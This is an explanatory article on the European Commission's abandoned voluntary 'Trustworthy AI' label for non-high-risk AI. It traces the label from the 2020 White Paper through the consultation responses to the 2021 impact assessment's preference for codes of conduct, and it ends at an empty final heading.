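# The EU's abandoned voluntary label for trustworthy AI outside the high-risk category

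## What label did the Commission propose, and how would it have worked?

In February 2020, the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws, proposed a voluntary quality label for trustworthy AI. The Commission was preparing mandatory rules for the riskiest uses of AI and intended the label for the rest. A company whose AI system fell outside the mandatory rules could have chosen to meet extra requirements and shown the label to its customers. No system had carried the label by April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and replaced the label with voluntary codes of conduct.

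The European Commission officially presented the idea in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document published on 19 February 2020 (COM(2020) 65). Two of its reasons for acting at EU level are relevant to the label. The Commission believed that lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, and it warned that separate national schemes could split up the EU's internal market. Denmark had already launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Malta had introduced a voluntary certification system for AI.

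### Which AI the mandatory rules would have covered

The European Commission wanted new mandatory requirements only for high-risk AI, and an application had to meet two tests to count as high-risk. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks can be expected. The new law would contain a complete list of these sectors, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. Second, the use itself had to be risky, since not every use of AI in a risky sector is. The Commission suggested judging this by whether the system produces legal or similarly significant effects for people, whether it could cause death, injury or significant damage, and whether the people affected could reasonably avoid its effects.

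The Commission allowed for exceptions and gave examples rather than a complete list. AI used for recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in every sector. So would remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database, and other intrusive surveillance technologies.

High-risk AI would have had to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for certain applications such as remote biometric identification. Before sale, it would also have had to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets its legal requirements. Depending on the product, EU law lets the provider (the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market) do this check or requires an outside body to do it. Toys and machinery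 already go through such assessments, after which the maker affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets the applicable EU rules. For high-risk AI, the Commission envisaged testing, inspection or certification, which could have included checks of the algorithms and the data sets used to develop them.

All other AI was non-high-risk, or "no-high risk" in the Commission's phrase. Existing law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights, product safety and liability still applied to it, but it would have faced none of the new requirements and no prior check. Because an application had to meet both tests to count as high-risk, a risky use in an unlisted sector fell outside the mandatory rules unless one of the exceptions applied. Automated credit decisions, for example, plainly have significant effects on individuals, yet finance was not among the sectors the Commission named,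 even though elsewhere the White Paper used the refusal of a credit card to illustrate human oversight of high-risk AI. Whether a lender's system was high-risk would have depended on the final list.

### From the leaked draft to section 5.G

A draft of the White Paper, leaked in mid-January 2020, listed voluntary labelling as a separate regulatory option, the first of five, according to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* on the news site Euractiv. The others were rules for public authorities and facial recognition, mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of public oversight. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *EU Commission grapples with regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) adds that the label's requirements would have built on the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI issued in April 2019 by an expert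 group the Commission had set up.

According to Stolton, the Commission already thought a combination of the last three options, which did not include the label, was most likely. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, noted that the Commission itself doubted a voluntary scheme could settle questions of safety and liability. They also criticised the draft for not naming the authority that would grant or enforce the label. They thought this important because of the problems with certification under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Companies rarely used it, they wrote, because national authorities interpreted the law differently and set different standards for the certificate.

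A second draft, dated 21 January, still included the label, now as "an alternative or supplement" to the mandatory criteria, in the words of Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. By 19 February the Commission had decided to make the label a supplement to those criteria.

The result was section 5.G of the White Paper, which is less than a page long. In it the European Commission described the label as "an option" and opened it to "economic operators" that the mandatory requirements did not cover. That meant developers of non-high-risk AI, deployers of it (those who use an AI system in their own work), or both. An operator that wanted the label could have taken one of two routes:

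- It could submit to the same requirements as high-risk AI.
- It could submit to a set of similar requirements that the EU would write specially for the scheme.

In return it would receive a quality label for its AI application. Buyers usually cannot inspect an AI system's training data or test its accuracy. The label would let them recognise at a glance that a product met "objective and standardised EU-wide benchmarks" beyond what the law already required, whereas the CE marking shows compliance with mandatory rules. The Commission hoped that more trust would lead to more use of AI.

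Developers and deployers would be free to choose whether to use the label, but its requirements would legally bind those that did, unlike an ordinary industry pledge. The scheme therefore needed a new legal instrument. Checks before and after the product reached the market would enforce the requirements.

Much would have depended on which of the two routes the EU chose. The Interactive Software Federation of Europe (ISFE), which represents the video games industry, argued in its *Comments to the European Commission Inception impact Assessment* (2020) that the first route, which required meeting all the high-risk requirements, would in effect turn a low-risk application into a high-risk one as soon as its developer opted in. The second route could have avoided this, but the Commission did not indicate what the special set of requirements would contain. It also did not say in section 5.G who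 would award the label, how thorough the checks would be, what would happen to an operator that broke the rules, or whether an operator could leave the scheme.

### The fuller design of 2021

Some of the answers came fourteen months later, but first, on 23 July 2020, the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short outline of its options for public comment. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) lists four options, from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI. The label was again a separate option, second on the list, although ISFE still understood it as a scheme for AI outside the high-risk category.

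The full version was the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff document SWD(2021) 84, which accompanied the AI Act proposal of 21 April 2021 and compared the policy options behind it. Option 1 was an EU law setting up a voluntary labelling scheme. A provider that joined would have had to meet five requirements:

- data governance and data quality
- traceability and documentation
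- algorithmic transparency and the provision of information
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and security

These five requirements are almost the same as the White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI, without the special rules for biometric identification. The Commission therefore ended up close to the first of the two routes in section 5.G. It did not draft a lighter set for simple systems, though it allowed that the scheme might distinguish between levels of risk. It called the five a "necessary minimum" and thought that many diligent businesses already met them. It had derived them from the 2019 ethics guidelines but left out some of what the guidelines contained. It omitted environmental and social well-being, for instance, because it considered this too vague for a legal act and too hard to put into practice. It saw no need for a separate privacy requirement, since the GDPR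 already dealt with that.

The provider would also have needed internal quality and risk management systems, with testing and validation to catch unintended effects before release. It would then have assessed its own AI system against the requirements. The Commission suggested that providers might use ALTAI for this, a self-assessment checklist that the expert group behind the guidelines had published in 2020.

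An authority designated by each member country would then register the provider's commitment and check whether the system complied. The provider could display the "Trustworthy AI" label only after both steps. The Commission did not specify whether the authority would check the provider's paperwork or test its software.

Supervision would have continued after the sale, partly because AI systems can change through software updates or further learning. The provider would have had to monitor its system's performance and correct problems, and the authority would have monitored the provider. For a minor first offence, the authority could have issued only recommendations and warnings. For anything more, it could have suspended the label, and for serious or repeated cases of misleading or inaccurate information it could have imposed fines in proportion to the company's size. The national authorities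 would have met regularly in a light EU network to apply the scheme consistently, which would have at least partly addressed the concern Gasparotti and Harta had raised about the GDPR certificates.

Option 1 placed no duties on those who only used a labelled system. The Commission thought such duties would be impractical, and not really voluntary, since the provider decides whether to seek the label. In this respect the scheme was narrower than the White Paper's, which deployers could also have joined.

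### From supplementary to stand-alone label

The larger change was in how the label related to mandatory requirements. The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and a supplementary label only for AI that was not high-risk. Option 1 would have replaced the requirements with a stand-alone label, which providers could have applied for whatever the risk of their systems.

Under the White Paper, a provider of recruitment software would have had to meet the high-risk requirements and could not have had the label. Under Option 1, the provider could have applied for the label or sold the software without it, with no new obligations. A buyer would therefore have had to interpret a missing label differently under each scheme. Under the White Paper, an unlabelled product could have been either high-risk and fully checked, or low-risk with a provider that had not sought the label.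 Under Option 1, even a dangerous system without a label might have met no AI-specific requirements.

The White Paper had proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, supplemented by a voluntary label for other AI. None of the five options that the European Commission compared in 2021 included this combination. The closest was Option 3+, which the Commission chose. It combined mandatory rules for high-risk AI with codes of conduct, which were voluntary commitments that providers or their associations would write for other AI. The only label in the comparison was a stand-alone one.

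### A hospital appointment system as an example

The European Commission gave a hospital's appointment scheduling system as an example of a use that is not high-risk. A software company might sell such a system, which uses past records to estimate how long each visit will last.

The classification comes from the White Paper. Healthcare would probably be a listed sector, so the system meets the first test. It fails the second, because a flaw in it "will normally not pose risks of such significance as to justify legislative intervention". The word "normally" allows for exceptions. If the software also decided which patients were urgent, a mistake could delay treatment, and the system might well count as high-risk. As it stands, the company has no obligations under the new requirements and needs no prior conformity assessment, but the GDPR still protects the patients' data.

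Under Section 5.G of the White Paper, either the company or the hospital, as deployer, may apply for the label. Whichever of them uses it is then bound by the requirements.

The next steps come from the impact assessment, under which only the company can join the scheme. The company checks that its records cover patients whose visits tend to run long, such as those who need an interpreter. It documents the data and the design, tells hospitals how accurate the estimates are, and makes sure that staff can override a booking. It also sets up quality and risk management, tests the software and completes the self-assessment. The national authority registers the commitment and carries out its check, and the company puts "Trustworthy AI" on the product. If an update later makes the estimates worse, the company has to correct them. If it keeps advertising the old accuracy figures, it risks losing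 the label and, if the breach is serious or repeated, a fine. The hospital has no duties under the scheme, so its staff don't have to use the override.

Suppose the same company also sells software that helps doctors find tumours. Under the White Paper, this software would very likely be high-risk, so it would face mandatory requirements and a conformity assessment before sale, and would be ineligible for the label. Under Option 1, existing medical-device law would still apply, but the five requirements would be optional. If the company met them, the software could carry the same label as the appointment system.

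## Who supported the label, and who objected?

About half of the respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought the label would be useful, and about a third did not. The Council, the European Parliament and 14 member states also supported voluntary labelling in 2020, though not always the kind the White Paper described. But many business associations feared that the label would burden companies, especially small ones, and the consumer organisation BEUC thought it would do too little to protect people.

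### What the consultation asked

The European Commission ran the consultation from 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, to 14 June. It received more than 1,250 contributions from all over the world, according to *Commission* (Wahl, 2020), a news item in the legal journal eucrim. Respondents filled in an online questionnaire and could also upload a position paper.

The questionnaire had one multiple-choice question on the label, followed by a box for comments of up to 500 characters. The Commission asked whether respondents thought voluntary labelling of AI "not considered high-risk" would be useful in addition to existing law. The options were "very much", "much", "rather not", "not at all" and "no opinion". *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the form completed by ACT, a trade association for app developers, contains the exact wording.

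The Commission reported that 50.5% of respondents found the label useful or very useful and 34% disagreed. Excluding the 15.5% who took neither side, about 60% were in favour. Public authorities, businesses and citizens tended to favour the label, while non-governmental organisations were divided.

These figures describe the people and organisations that chose to take part, who are not a representative sample of the public or of the AI industry. Each answer counted equally, whether it came from a private citizen or an association with hundreds of member companies. A software company could tick "much" without intending to apply for the label. The Commission did not ask whether applicants should meet the full high-risk requirements or a special set, although the two options would have produced very different schemes. It also did not ask respondents to compare the label with codes of conduct.

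Respondents agreed far more about the requirements behind the label than about the label itself. Between 83% and 89% rated each of the five proposed requirements for high-risk AI, such as human oversight and good training data, as important or very important, according to the European Commission's impact assessment. They disagreed about how much AI the law should cover. Wahl reports that 42.5% wanted to limit new mandatory rules to high-risk AI, while 30.6% had doubts about this limit. It is therefore hard to tell why 34% rejected the label. Some may have wanted no further rules for low-risk AI, even voluntary ones, while others may have wanted mandatory rules for it and seen the label as a poor substitute.

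### Why the position papers were more critical

The position papers were less favourable. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) examined 408 of them for the Commission. It recorded up to three main arguments from each paper, so its counts are minimums. At least 52 papers discussed the label. Of these, at least 21 were sceptical and at least eight were explicitly in favour, while many of the others made comments that fitted neither group.

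This does not necessarily contradict the questionnaire. Ticking "much" takes a moment, but an organisation that mildly liked the label had little reason to make it a main point of a position paper, while one that expected costs from it had much more reason to do so. The papers are therefore useful for understanding the objections, but a poor basis for estimating how many people shared them.

Renda and colleagues also found that businesses were split. Most of the business associations that mentioned the label were sceptical (at least 11), as were most of the small and medium-sized companies (at least three). Most of the large companies that mentioned it tended to favour it (at least four). The numbers are tiny, but the pattern is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many products.

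Non-governmental organisations mostly wrote about issues other than the label. At least 16 stressed fundamental rights, and at least five asked for compulsory or voluntary assessments of AI's impact on those rights. Global Partners Digital (2020), a group that promotes human rights online, opened its response by welcoming the White Paper's attention to human rights.

### What the Council, the member states and the Parliament wanted

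The Council, where ministers of the member states meet, backed a voluntary labelling scheme in its conclusions of 9 June 2020, before the consultation closed. It placed the label within a risk-based approach that could include new regulation, broadly as the White Paper had.

The 14 member states went into more detail in their 2020 position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, subtitled "two sides of the same coin", meaning innovation and trust. Denmark initiated the paper, and the other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Germany and Italy did not sign. *Politico* reported on 8 October 2020 that the signatories were asking the Commission not to over-regulate AI. Denmark was also working on a label at home, which *Denmark*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes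 as a scheme intended to promote the ethical use of data.

The ministers wanted a European label that would show citizens, businesses and public bodies which applications used AI and data responsibly. Companies would then have a commercial reason "to go beyond the letter of the law". The ministers also expected the label to help European companies present themselves abroad as the trustworthy alternative to their competitors.

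The ministers' label was close in purpose to the White Paper's but differed in legal form. They listed labelling as a type of soft law, together with self-regulation and other voluntary practices, whereas the White Paper's label would have legally bound every company that chose to use it. They also did not restrict their label to non-high-risk AI. Their support for it was part of a case for lighter regulation. They accepted new legislation for serious risks that existing law failed to address, but they wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", which would have left more systems to voluntary measures.

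The European Parliament supported labelling as part of a stricter system. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, it asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI and attached a draft that included a European certificate of ethical compliance. National authorities would have had to assess high-risk AI and would have issued the certificate to systems that passed. Developers, deployers and users of other AI could have applied for it voluntarily. The Parliament's list of requirements was also longer than the Commission's. It included social responsibility and gender equality, which the Commission later left out of its own list for the same reasons it left out environmental well-being.

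Under the White Paper, the company could have used the label for its hospital appointment system but not for its tumour-detection software. Under the Parliament's plan, both products could have carried the certificate, but only the tumour software would have had to undergo the assessment. The ministers' paper leaves open whether the tumour software could have had a label. The Commission, the Parliament and the ministers can all fairly be called supporters of voluntary labelling, but they had not agreed on a scheme.

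### Would buyers have been able to trust the label?

Supporters in the consultation mostly repeated the Commission's argument that a visible sign of quality would increase trust. The consultancy PwC thought a label could be useful for lower-risk uses of AI. It argued more generally that organisations earn trust through accountability, transparency, monitoring and sound governance. A label could tell customers about this work when they would not otherwise learn of it.

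BEUC (2020), which represents consumer organisations across Europe, replied that a label is only as good as the requirements and enforcement behind it. It did not think a voluntary scheme could give consumers meaningful protection, even for low-risk applications, and wanted to consider a label only once clear legal rules and enforcement were in place. It wanted the rules first because it believed the law should set some basic obligations, for example on transparency, for all AI, including the systems for which the White Paper offered a voluntary label. These obligations would become stricter as the risk increased.

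The White Paper's binding requirements and checks partly address BEUC's objection. They do not cover systems whose providers never apply for the label, and a provider with something to hide is unlikely to apply.

BEUC also pointed out that a food, fair-trade or environmental label describes a product that stays much the same, whereas an algorithm may behave differently after an update or further learning, and consumers cannot easily find out. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a digital industry association, made a proposal for high-risk AI that could also address this problem. Certifiers could examine how a company develops and tests its systems instead of examining each product. The company could then release new versions without a fresh assessment every time.

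For the hospital software, such a certificate would show that the company tests every update, but not that the latest update correctly estimates visit lengths for patients who need an interpreter. BEUC preferred "continued conformity", under which a product must meet the requirements throughout its life and authorities can check it at any time. A hospital would then learn more about the software it uses, but someone would have to pay for the repeated checks.

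Accurate labels can also mislead. Nutrition and energy-efficiency labels have sometimes given shoppers a false sense of trust and made it harder to choose the product that suits them best. Renda and colleagues found that some position papers predicted an AI label would confuse consumers rather than build their trust. A hospital might take a "Trustworthy AI" label to mean that its appointment software is accurate, when it mainly means that the company has met requirements on data, documentation and testing.

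DIGITALEUROPE suggested a use for the label that would reduce this danger. It doubted the label's value as regulation and did not believe the label could settle who was accountable or liable, but it thought providers could use it to give information about quality, so that customers could compare products. The label would then have to give more detail than a seal of approval. If two appointment systems both passed, for example, a hospital would still want to know how far off each one's estimates were on average. The White Paper proposed a label that buyers could recognise at a glance, which was closer to a seal.

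### What would it have done to small companies?

ACT objected that a voluntary label on top of existing law would create an unfair difference between companies that could afford to comply and those that could not. The Scottish Government was similarly concerned that products without the label might look inferior even if nothing was wrong with them. For example, a small company whose appointment software was as accurate as a larger competitor's might lose a hospital's order because it had not paid for the extra documentation and testing.

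The 14 ministers had presented the same effect as an advantage. A label makes customers prefer the products of companies that earn it, so other companies lose sales. Whether this is fair depends on why a company has no label. The scheme is meant to take sales from companies that neglect their data and testing, but it would also penalise a company that works just as carefully and is too small to pay for the procedure.

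The label could have been expensive for companies. Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the five requirements would cost about €29,000 a year for an AI product that had cost €170,000 to develop. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates are for mandatory rules and include work that many companies already do, and the special set of requirements mentioned in the White Paper might have been cheaper to meet. Still, a company with one product might see the label differently from a company with 50, because most of the cost of a quality management system can be shared among products.

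The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a Canadian research organisation, supported a voluntary label for systems outside the high-risk category but wanted strong economic incentives to go with it. Companies may not bother to join a voluntary scheme, and incentives would give them a reason to. The effect on ACT's objection would depend on the type of incentive. A grant towards the cost of compliance would help small companies take part. A preference for labelled products in public purchasing would make the label more valuable, which would leave companies that could not afford it even further behind.

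### Was it too early for a label?

Several business groups called the label premature or doubted that it could work soon. ACT predicted that any labelling system would be out of date by the time it took effect, because the technology was changing so quickly. In *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, by contrast, the ministers of the 14 states favoured soft law partly because AI was developing quickly. They thought voluntary measures would let governments learn about its problems as they went along.

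ACT's point is convincing for detailed technical tests, which can become outdated quickly, but less so for requirements such as keeping records of training data or letting staff override a decision, which do not depend on one technique. ACT accepted that voluntary labels may be useful where there is no legislation. Non-high-risk AI only partly met that condition, since general laws covered it but the planned AI rules would not.

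DIGITALEUROPE called the label premature for a different reason. It complained that the White Paper gave very little information about what the label would look like or what companies would have to do to get it. It also noted that consumers and business customers might need different labels. A hospital can ask a supplier for test results, but someone downloading an app usually has only its description to rely on.

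In its *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) accepted that a label might increase trust in AI but found the proposal vague. It asked which authority would oversee the scheme and what would happen if a company had problems obtaining the label, whereas DIGITALEUROPE seems to have assumed that providers would award the label to themselves.

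DIGITALEUROPE wanted industry to provide common standards, adapted to individual sectors where necessary. The Commission would supervise the scheme and every member state would endorse it, so that the label would mean the same thing throughout the EU. This would probably not have satisfied BEUC, which wanted legal rules first and distrusted companies' self-assessments, at least for high-risk AI.

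AmCham EU also asked whether the label would end up as a general requirement for all AI systems. The White Paper let each company decide whether to apply for it, but customers could have made it necessary in practice. If most hospitals bought only labelled software, the appointment-system company would have had to obtain the label or leave the market. Supporters who wanted higher standards would have seen that as a success, but it would have given a business association that had accepted the label because it was voluntary a reason to oppose it.

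## Why did the Commission choose codes of conduct instead?

In April 2021 the Commission rejected two different labels. It compared a stand-alone label in detail with four other options and found it too weak to replace mandatory rules. It dismissed a label that would supplement mandatory rules, which the White Paper had proposed, in a single paragraph. Most of the objections to the stand-alone label no longer apply once mandatory rules cover high-risk AI, so that paragraph contains almost all of the case against the supplementary label.

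### How the stand-alone label scored

The European Commission compared every option with a baseline in which the EU had no comprehensive law on AI. Apart from the label, the options were separate laws for particular uses (Option 2), mandatory requirements for high-risk AI (Option 3), the same requirements plus codes of conduct (Option 3+), and mandatory requirements for all AI (Option 4). Each was meant to serve four objectives: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement, and a single market without conflicting national rules.

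The Commission rated the stand-alone label no better than the baseline on safety and rights. It accepted that labelled systems would carry less risk, since providers would face sanctions for false claims. It also thought the label might become so common that every company would have to earn it. But nothing guaranteed this, and the makers of the riskiest systems could choose not to take part.

The Commission also rated the label no better than the baseline on legal certainty or enforcement. The label would not have settled how existing law applies to AI. It would have improved supervision of labelled systems, but there might have been few of them, and it would have existed alongside a series of national laws. The Commission rated the label partially better than the baseline only on the single market. Buyers could have relied on a labelled product from any member state, although governments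 that found the label too weak might still have passed their own laws.

This assessment seems sound. The Commission mentioned recruitment software that might be profitable only if its provider did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. Such a provider would not apply for a label, and under Option 1 no other part of the new law would have covered it.

A supplementary label, however, would not have had to cover such software, so its lack of legal certainty would have mattered less. Codes of conduct would not provide legal certainty either, and the Commission defended them with the same argument, that medium- and low-risk systems had less need for it.

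The Commission also treated uncertain uptake differently for the label and the codes. It did not know how many companies would adopt either. This counted heavily against the label (Option 1), but the Commission reasoned that any trust the codes created would add to the trust created by the mandatory rules. It therefore rated the mandatory rules with codes (Option 3+) above the mandatory rules alone (Option 3) for their effect on the single market. A label added to the mandatory rules could have had the same benefit, but the Commission left it out of the comparison and listed it in a table of discarded alternatives.

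### The paragraph on the supplementary label

The paragraph is in section 5.5 of the impact assessment, where the European Commission describes Option 3+. It gives four reasons for not adding a label for non-high-risk AI:

- The label could still be too complex and costly for small and medium-sized companies.
- Buyers might confuse it with the CE marking on high-risk AI.
- It would take a long time to write standards for what might be a very large number of different systems.
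- The label had received mixed reactions in the consultation.

The Commission gave no figures in the paragraph. Other parts of the impact assessment contain figures and arguments relevant to each reason, and some of them count against the reasons given.

### Would it have cost small companies too much?

The Commission did not estimate the cost of a supplementary label, but its estimate for meeting the five requirements is a reasonable guide if the label would have used the same ones. It counted three costs for the supplier of an AI system: €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and traceability, and €3,627 for providing information. The total is €10,780, which the Commission rounded to about €10,000. It then assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

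It put the extra cost of €6,000–7,000 at roughly 4–5% of the average development cost of €170,000. That is slightly too high, since €6,000 is 3.5% of that amount and €7,000 is 4.1%.

To get a figure for the whole market, the Commission used the highest forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion. Between 4% and 5% of that is €2.6 billion to €3.25 billion, or "about €3 billion". The lowest forecast, €30 billion, would give only €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion. The €3 billion is a theoretical maximum, reached only if the market is large and every AI system in it meets all the requirements, which would mean about 380,000 systems at €170,000 each.

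The same ceiling appears in three of the options:

| Option | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: stand-alone label | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | €0 |
| Option 3: mandatory rules for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | around €100 million |
| Option 3+: the same, plus codes of conduct | the same, or up to €3 billion if all other AI followed a code | slightly above €100 million |
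| Option 4: mandatory rules for all AI | around €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission gave the stand-alone label and the codes the same maximum cost. In the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), it added that following a code would probably cost less than meeting the high-risk requirements. It explained in the full assessment that this was because codes would probably contain fewer requirements. But a label could have had fewer requirements too, since the White Paper had suggested a special set of requirements as one of its two routes.

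The cost objection is also hard to reconcile with what the European Commission wrote about small companies elsewhere. It argued that they would apply for a stand-alone label only if the gain in credibility outweighed the cost, so "proportionality is ensured by design". The same reasoning applies to a supplementary label. The Commission also concluded that the mandatory requirements, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, would not keep small companies out of the market, although it conceded that some might avoid certain high-risk products. It is therefore odd to call these costs too high for a label that small companies could decline.

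ACT had made a better version of the objection in the consultation, arguing that small companies that could not afford the label would lose customers to companies that could. The Commission put average annual value added (roughly a company's sales minus what it buys from others) at €174,000 for a small or medium-sized company, €69,000 for a company with fewer than ten employees and €71.6 million for a large company. A cost of €7,000 would be 4% of the first amount, 10% of the second and about 0.01% of the third.

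The true cost could also be much higher than €7,000. The Commission took its figures from Renda and colleagues, whose total was about €29,000. It left out €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and €7,764 for human oversight, because that cost falls mainly on users. Renda and colleagues made their own reduction of about 36% to account for normal business practice and learning over time. This would lower their total to about €18,700, or 11% of the development cost. They also described the costs as annual, whereas the Commission treated the supplier's share as a cost of developing each new system.

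Neither percentage includes the far larger cost of setting up a quality management system, which Option 1 required and a supplementary label might also have required. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, later stressed in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that only companies without a quality management system would pay the full amount. It was replying to another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which had put the cost of the AI Act at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected that this figure applied the requirements to all AI and ignored what companies already do. Both corrections are fair for the market as a whole, but a young company with one product may well have no quality management system yet.

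Small companies face a further problem that the averages don't show. Renda and colleagues assumed that costs rise in proportion to the value of the system, so a system worth €340,000 counts as two units and a cheaper one as a fraction of a unit. If the hospital appointment system had cost €50,000 to develop, 4% would be only €2,000. But the company would still have to learn the requirements and write the documentation, and some of that work takes just as long for a cheap product.

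The objection is therefore weak if based on the Commission's own figures, but considerably stronger if based on figures from the study it commissioned. It is strongest against a label that includes the full requirements and a quality management system, and weaker against the lighter version that the White Paper had left open as an option.

### Would buyers have confused it with the CE marking?

This objection applies only to a supplementary label, because Option 1 would have created no new CE marking for AI that buyers could confuse with the label. Under the White Paper's plan, a hospital might have bought tumour-detection software with a CE marking and an appointment system with a "Trustworthy AI" label. Because the label sounds like the higher distinction, the buyer could easily have concluded that the appointment system had passed the stricter test, when only the tumour software would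 have had to pass a conformity assessment before sale.

The risk of confusion is real, but the Commission did not say how large it was or whether a different name or design for the label would have reduced it. Some confusion would exist even without a label. A toy with a simple AI feature carries the CE marking because it meets the rules for toys, and a parent might assume that the marking covers the AI as well. A separate label could have made it clearer what the CE marking covers. Codes of conduct can also confuse buyers, particularly if several associations write different ones and their members advertise them.

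### Would the standards have taken too long?

The European Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The rest would have included appointment systems, spam filters, games and many products not yet invented. One standard for keeping records might have worked for most of them, but a single standard for accuracy would have been harder to write, because an error that is acceptable in a film recommendation may be unacceptable in an estimate of how long a patient's visit will last. Even the standards for high-risk AI later fell behind schedule, which makes the Commission's caution look wiser.

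Yet the Commission did not raise this problem against Option 1, which was open to all AI systems. It even expected Options 3, 3+ and 4 to make standards much simpler to develop and to produce a consistent and comprehensive set, although Option 4 would have applied mandatory requirements to all AI. If standards for all AI were feasible under Option 4, it is unclear why they were such an obstacle for a voluntary label, which could have started with a few kinds of product.

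Under codes of conduct, industry associations have to decide what good data or adequate accuracy means for each kind of system. They can start with the products they know and do not have to agree on one answer for the whole EU. That is quicker, but it gives up the common benchmark that was the main point of the label.

### Were the reactions mixed?

Reactions to the label were mixed, but not especially negative. In the questionnaire, supporters outnumbered opponents by 50.5% to 34%. The Commission reported this, along with the political backing for a label, in a box directly below its reference to mixed reactions. The position papers, in which sceptics outnumbered supporters, fit the description "mixed" better.

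The Commission did not apply the same standard to its other choices. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted to limit new mandatory rules to high-risk AI, but the Commission adopted that limit. It also had no comparable figure on support for codes of conduct. The consultation is a reason to design a label carefully, but it does not show that respondents preferred codes.

### Did anyone check these reasons?

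The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), a body within the Commission that checks the quality of its impact assessments, reviewed two drafts. It discussed the first on 16 December 2020 and rejected it. The board complained that the options were incomplete and that the Commission had not explained why it had discarded some of them. It also wanted the Commission to make better use of the consultation and give a more balanced account of different groups' views, including those of small companies and relevant minorities.

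The Commission submitted a new draft on 23 February 2021, and this time the board approved it. The board still found that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost levels or given their sources. The board could not easily judge whether fixed costs would keep small companies or newcomers out of the market. It also asked the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from those in the supporting study.

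Neither opinion mentions labelling, so the board's approval and criticism don't show what it thought of the label or the four reasons. In its first opinion, the board asked to see the options that the Commission had considered and discarded, which may help explain why the paragraph exists. The published assessment contains a table of these options, including the supplementary label. The board's concern about small companies may also explain why the Commission put those companies' costs first, though this is only a guess.

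The supporting study by Renda and colleagues estimated costs for three cases: no new rules, rules for high-risk AI only, and rules for all new AI. It did not compare a label with codes of conduct, so the Commission had no independent estimate for the choice it made in section 5.5.

### What the codes offered instead

Under Option 3+, the European Commission would encourage industry associations and other representative bodies to write codes of conduct for non-high-risk AI. The codes could adapt the five mandatory requirements to the lower risk of these systems. They could also cover matters the Commission had left out of those requirements, such as environmental and social well-being. Providers could choose whether to follow a code, but would have to complete its self-assessment before advertising that they followed it.

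There would be no label or certificate. The Commission would neither approve nor enforce the codes, but false or misleading claims to follow one would count as an unfair commercial practice. The Commission would evaluate the system later and propose changes if necessary. A few transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, would apply whether or not a provider followed a code.

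For the hospital appointment system, an association of health software companies might write a code that requires members to test their estimates on patients who need an interpreter. The company could follow the code, check its own product and tell hospitals that it had done so, without registering with an authority or waiting for approval. But the company could sign up only if an association had written a suitable code.

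The Commission only touched on the best argument for codes of conduct, which is that a public label means an authority vouches for a product, and it can do that honestly only if it checks the product. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise either the mandatory rules or a labelling scheme. If 85% of the roughly 380,000 systems in its calculation had been eligible for the supplementary label, and providers had applied for one in ten of those, the 27 national authorities would have received more than 32,000 applications, or about 1,200 each.

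Superficial checks of each application would have made the label less trustworthy, while thorough checks would have taken staff away from high-risk AI. Outside help would have been hard to find. Renda and colleagues reported that very few bodies were qualified to carry out conformity assessments and that exhaustive software testing was considered impossible. It makes sense to assign scarce inspectors to tumour-detection software before appointment systems. The Commission could also have added a label later if the codes had worked badly.

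But the Commission claimed more for the codes than this argument supports. It thought Option 3+ would be "highly relevant" in healthcare, because it should be possible to show that even systems that are not strictly high-risk are trustworthy. In the same passage, it expected little from the stand-alone label in healthcare, because voluntary commitments do not create the same confidence as legal requirements. The codes are also voluntary, and they lack the check by an authority that the label would have included.

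The threat of legal action does not fully make up for this. EU law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers, so a hospital misled about an appointment system would have to rely on its contract or on other laws. The hospital might learn little even from an honest claim. One company could follow a code that requires detailed accuracy tests while its competitor follows one that requires only a written policy, and both could truthfully advertise that they comply with a code of conduct for trustworthy AI.

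## Would a label have worked better than the codes of conduct?

Buyers would probably have learned more from an EU label than they can from codes of conduct, if someone competent had checked the labelled products. The evidence is indirect, because the label never existed and the codes have hardly begun. Experiments mostly suggest that labels make people trust AI products more, though at least one found no effect. Extra trust helps people only if the product is trustworthy.

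### What the law says about the codes

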